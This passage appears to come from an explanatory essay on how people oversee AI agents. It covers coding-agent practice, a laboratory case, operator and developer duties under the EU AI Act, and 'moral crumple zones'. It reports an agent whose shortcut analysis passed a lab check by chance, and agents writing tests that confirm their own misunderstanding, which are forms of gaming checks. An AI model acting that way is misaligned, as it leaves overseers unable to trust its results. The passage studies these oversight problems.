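Developers set limits and operators monitor, but the programmers could switch between the two roles within a minute. One found that an agent that had gone off track did not recover when given the right context, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The programmer only needed evidence that the run was going badly to stop the agent, but had to guess the cause to rewrite the prompt, and one successful rerun would not confirm the guess.

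A rewritten prompt also helps with only one task. The participants mainly controlled their agents through prompts and used standing instructions less, although one called the instruction file "the most important asset." A programmer can therefore learn something as an operator and fail to apply it as a developer. After a restart, a coding tool could offer to add the correction to the standing instructions.

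The programmers rarely watched an agent closely while it worked. When working on important software, they usually gave agents small tasks, which one programmer said took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, so monitoring may matter more than it did in 2025.

The programmers did most of their oversight after the run, when they relied on four shortcuts. They judged the work by the agent's plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding nothing suspicious. Another gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when they agreed.

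Dhanorkar and Passi regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody has time to check everything. That defense is fair for a prototype, where a mistake does little harm. One participant still read and approved every line of software that other people depended on.

The shortcuts are riskier when the agent also supplies the standard for judging its work. If an agent misunderstands a request and writes both the code and the tests from that misunderstanding, the tests will pass. For this reason, one participant wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is the hardest shortcut to defend, since a programmer can read every line of code in a language they barely know and still miss a mistake.

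The interviews record what programmers say they do, so they don't measure how many errors programmers miss. Most participants were experienced people at well-funded companies, and Dhanorkar and Passi expect others to have more difficulty.

### People who can stop an agent but cannot judge its output

Being able to stop an agent is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to stop it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that was testing agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, its answer was close enough to pass the laboratory's test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they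 reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

An invented example shows why the shortcut matters. If three flies speed up by 2, 5 and 8 millimeters a second, the average and the middle value are both 5. If the next three speed up by 2, 5 and 14, the average is 7, but the middle value is still 5. An office worker supervising this agent could stop it at any time but would have no reason to, because both answers look plausible.

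The office worker could still check that the agent had the right data file, was within its budget and was about to send the results to the right person. An expert could also give the worker a simple way to check the analysis. In a related task, a researcher at the laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. An office worker could learn to read this plot in a few minutes.

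However, the plot would look normal even if every label were off by one video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The office worker therefore needs to know what the plot cannot show and to have an expert review the method before anyone relies on the result.

When an office worker and an expert divide the work, each may leave the decision to the other. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk when they applied their oversight framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. The company should decide in advance who releases the result and what happens if the expert does not reply.

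### Agents built on another company's model

A firm that writes an agent's instructions and connects its tools is one of the agent's developers, even if it buys the model from another company. It can fix a badly worded instruction but not a fault in the model. The model's maker can change the model but may never see the refunds or job applications the agent handles. If errors rise after a model update, the firm has the evidence of harm and the maker knows what changed, so neither may be able to explain the problem alone.

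The firm can protect itself by keeping its own records of model versions and results, testing each update on old cases, and staying on the previous version if the maker allows it. Passi and Singh would also make access to relevant logs and a right to independent assessment conditions of adopting an agent, so that investigators do not depend on the seller's goodwill after an incident. These terms are sensible, but a small firm may lack the bargaining power to get them. A firm that cannot get them has more reason to limit what the agent may do without approval.

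### What operators and developers owe each other

Developers have to tell operators what the agent cannot do, how it tends to fail and what each signal means. Operators have to tell developers what was happening at the time, what harm resulted and what they did about it. For the refund agent that paid 30 customers twice, the exchange might look like this:

| Direction | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
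| Developer to operator | Known limits | The agent cannot tell whether a returned item is damaged |
| Developer to operator | Failure modes | The payment tool may pay twice when the payment service is slow |
| Developer to operator | Meaning of a signal | "Successful" means that the service carried out a request, not that the customer received only one refund |
| Operator to developer | Context | The payment service was slow that hour |
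| Operator to developer | Harm | 30 customers received a second refund, $2,400 in all, since recovered |
| Operator to developer | Intervention | Paused payments and reversed the second payment on each order |

Developers may learn of a failure mode only after it has caused harm, and their list of known failure modes will never be complete. They can also have reasons to withhold what they know. Skraaning and colleagues report that Boeing deliberately left MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual and training, with the US aviation regulator's approval. Minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification and training. A company selling an agent may similarly worry that a frank list of failures will put off customers, so a short list does not necessarily mean the agent is reliable.

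Operators' interventions are easy to leave out of the record, and the omission can mislead developers. Once the refund operator has reversed the duplicates, the accounts balance again, and a developer who looks only at the day's totals will see no fault. If an agent fails on 20 of 100 tasks and operators correct 15 of those failures, the final results show a 5% failure rate, although the agent's own rate is 20%.

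*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* points out that current logs typically record inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over roles or from breakdowns in how people delegate work, oversee it and repair mistakes. Software could record most of an intervention automatically, including the time, the button the operator pressed and the state of the run. The operator would then only need to add a line explaining why they stepped in. Without that explanation, a developer may not be able to tell a rescue from a needless interruption.

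Operators' reports are also a biased sample, because they include only the problems that operators noticed. If developers fix only those problems, they could make the agent's visible failures rarer but leave the hidden ones in place. They should also examine a random sample of unreported runs.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of this exchange for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Both are usually organizations; the deployer employs the operators, and the provider employs at least some of the developers.

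| Article | Provider's duty | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build in automatic logs | Use the logs to monitor the system |
| 13 | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions | Interpret and use the output appropriately |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it, and identify suitable oversight measures | Carry out the measures assigned to it |
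| 26 | Receive reports of risks and serious incidents | Follow the instructions, appoint overseers, monitor, report and keep logs |

The logs have to serve both organizations. *Article 12*, as reprinted by RGPD, requires the logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use.

In the European Commission's edition of the Act, *Article 14* lists what a system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system "in a safe state," since an abrupt stop can itself do harm.

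The system must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. An on-screen warning would be a weak way to do this, because people in the air traffic experiment knew the advice could be wrong and often accepted it anyway.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A person who can stop the system but cannot judge its output would not meet that standard alone. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

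Deployers also have to monitor the system and inform providers "where relevant," but the two may disagree about whether that includes small corrections. The provider may never learn of the 15 rescued tasks in the earlier example unless the two companies agree on what to report. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. A firm that runs an agent on another company's servers may have only some of the logs.

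A company can be both provider and deployer, for example if it builds a hiring agent for its own use. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer also takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on another company's system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. It might then have to explain a system whose model it cannot inspect. The EU AI Act provides for free template contract terms, but its text, as reprinted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also protects suppliers' trade secrets.

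None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The delay was partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready, and it concerned providers' quality management.

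### Transparency for different audiences

IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, divides people by what they need to know instead of by legal role. Skraaning and colleagues describe the 2020 draft, which named five audiences: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public. The standard was to set measurable levels of transparency for each, from a minimum to the highest achievable, so that designers could assess their own systems.

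This approach rates transparency separately for each audience, so an agent with a complete trace and an unreadable screen could rate highly for investigators and poorly for users. Operators would count as users, but developers were not one of the five audiences. Their needs are closest to those of accident investigators, who also have to establish why something happened, although developers then have to find a change that prevents it. A high rating shows only that people can get certain information, so a company still has to test whether its operators notice errors with it.

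### Responsibility without the means to act

Passi and Singh argue that companies often make people responsible for agents they lack the means to oversee. In their account, people can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can and cannot do, can see enough of its work, and have enough control over it. Companies tend to provide ways to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a useful account of what an agent has done. As an example of companies' assurances, they quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, which told users "you're always in control."

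A person in this position may take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. Passi and Singh call such people "moral crumple zones," Madeleine Clare Elish's term, which comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They want organizations that use agents to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, inspect its trace or demand a rerun, and to give those people time, training and staff. Their fieldwork in a laboratory that tests agents shows how hard it is to review an agent's work, but it provides little evidence about how often employers blame operators unfairly.

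Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism, including that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They still argue for human oversight because technical safeguards leave some risks, and people can catch errors, make judgments about fairness and take over when a system reaches its limits. Their approach divides the work among several roles, so that it does not all depend on one person watching a screen. They say real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems with several models or agents, which might also need built-in limits before deployment.

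Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them clarify responsibilities and find gaps, but this does not show that oversight reduced harm. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a better standard than whether a person was present.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how far to rely on oversight than about what good oversight requires. Passi and Singh also think that people will always need to oversee agents and that builders and employers should share the responsibility. It is unclear whether companies can provide the necessary conditions at a reasonable cost, and the answer probably varies by task. Equipping someone to stop duplicate refunds is much easier than equipping them to find a flawed method in a scientific analysis.

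A company can test this before making anyone responsible, using planted errors like those suggested earlier for keeping operators in practice. If the operator catches only five of 50, the company should not count on that person as a safeguard or blame them for missing similar errors later. It could give the operator better information or more time, then repeat the test. If the result does not improve, the company should restrict what the agent can do, because the company decided to let it act with so little protection.
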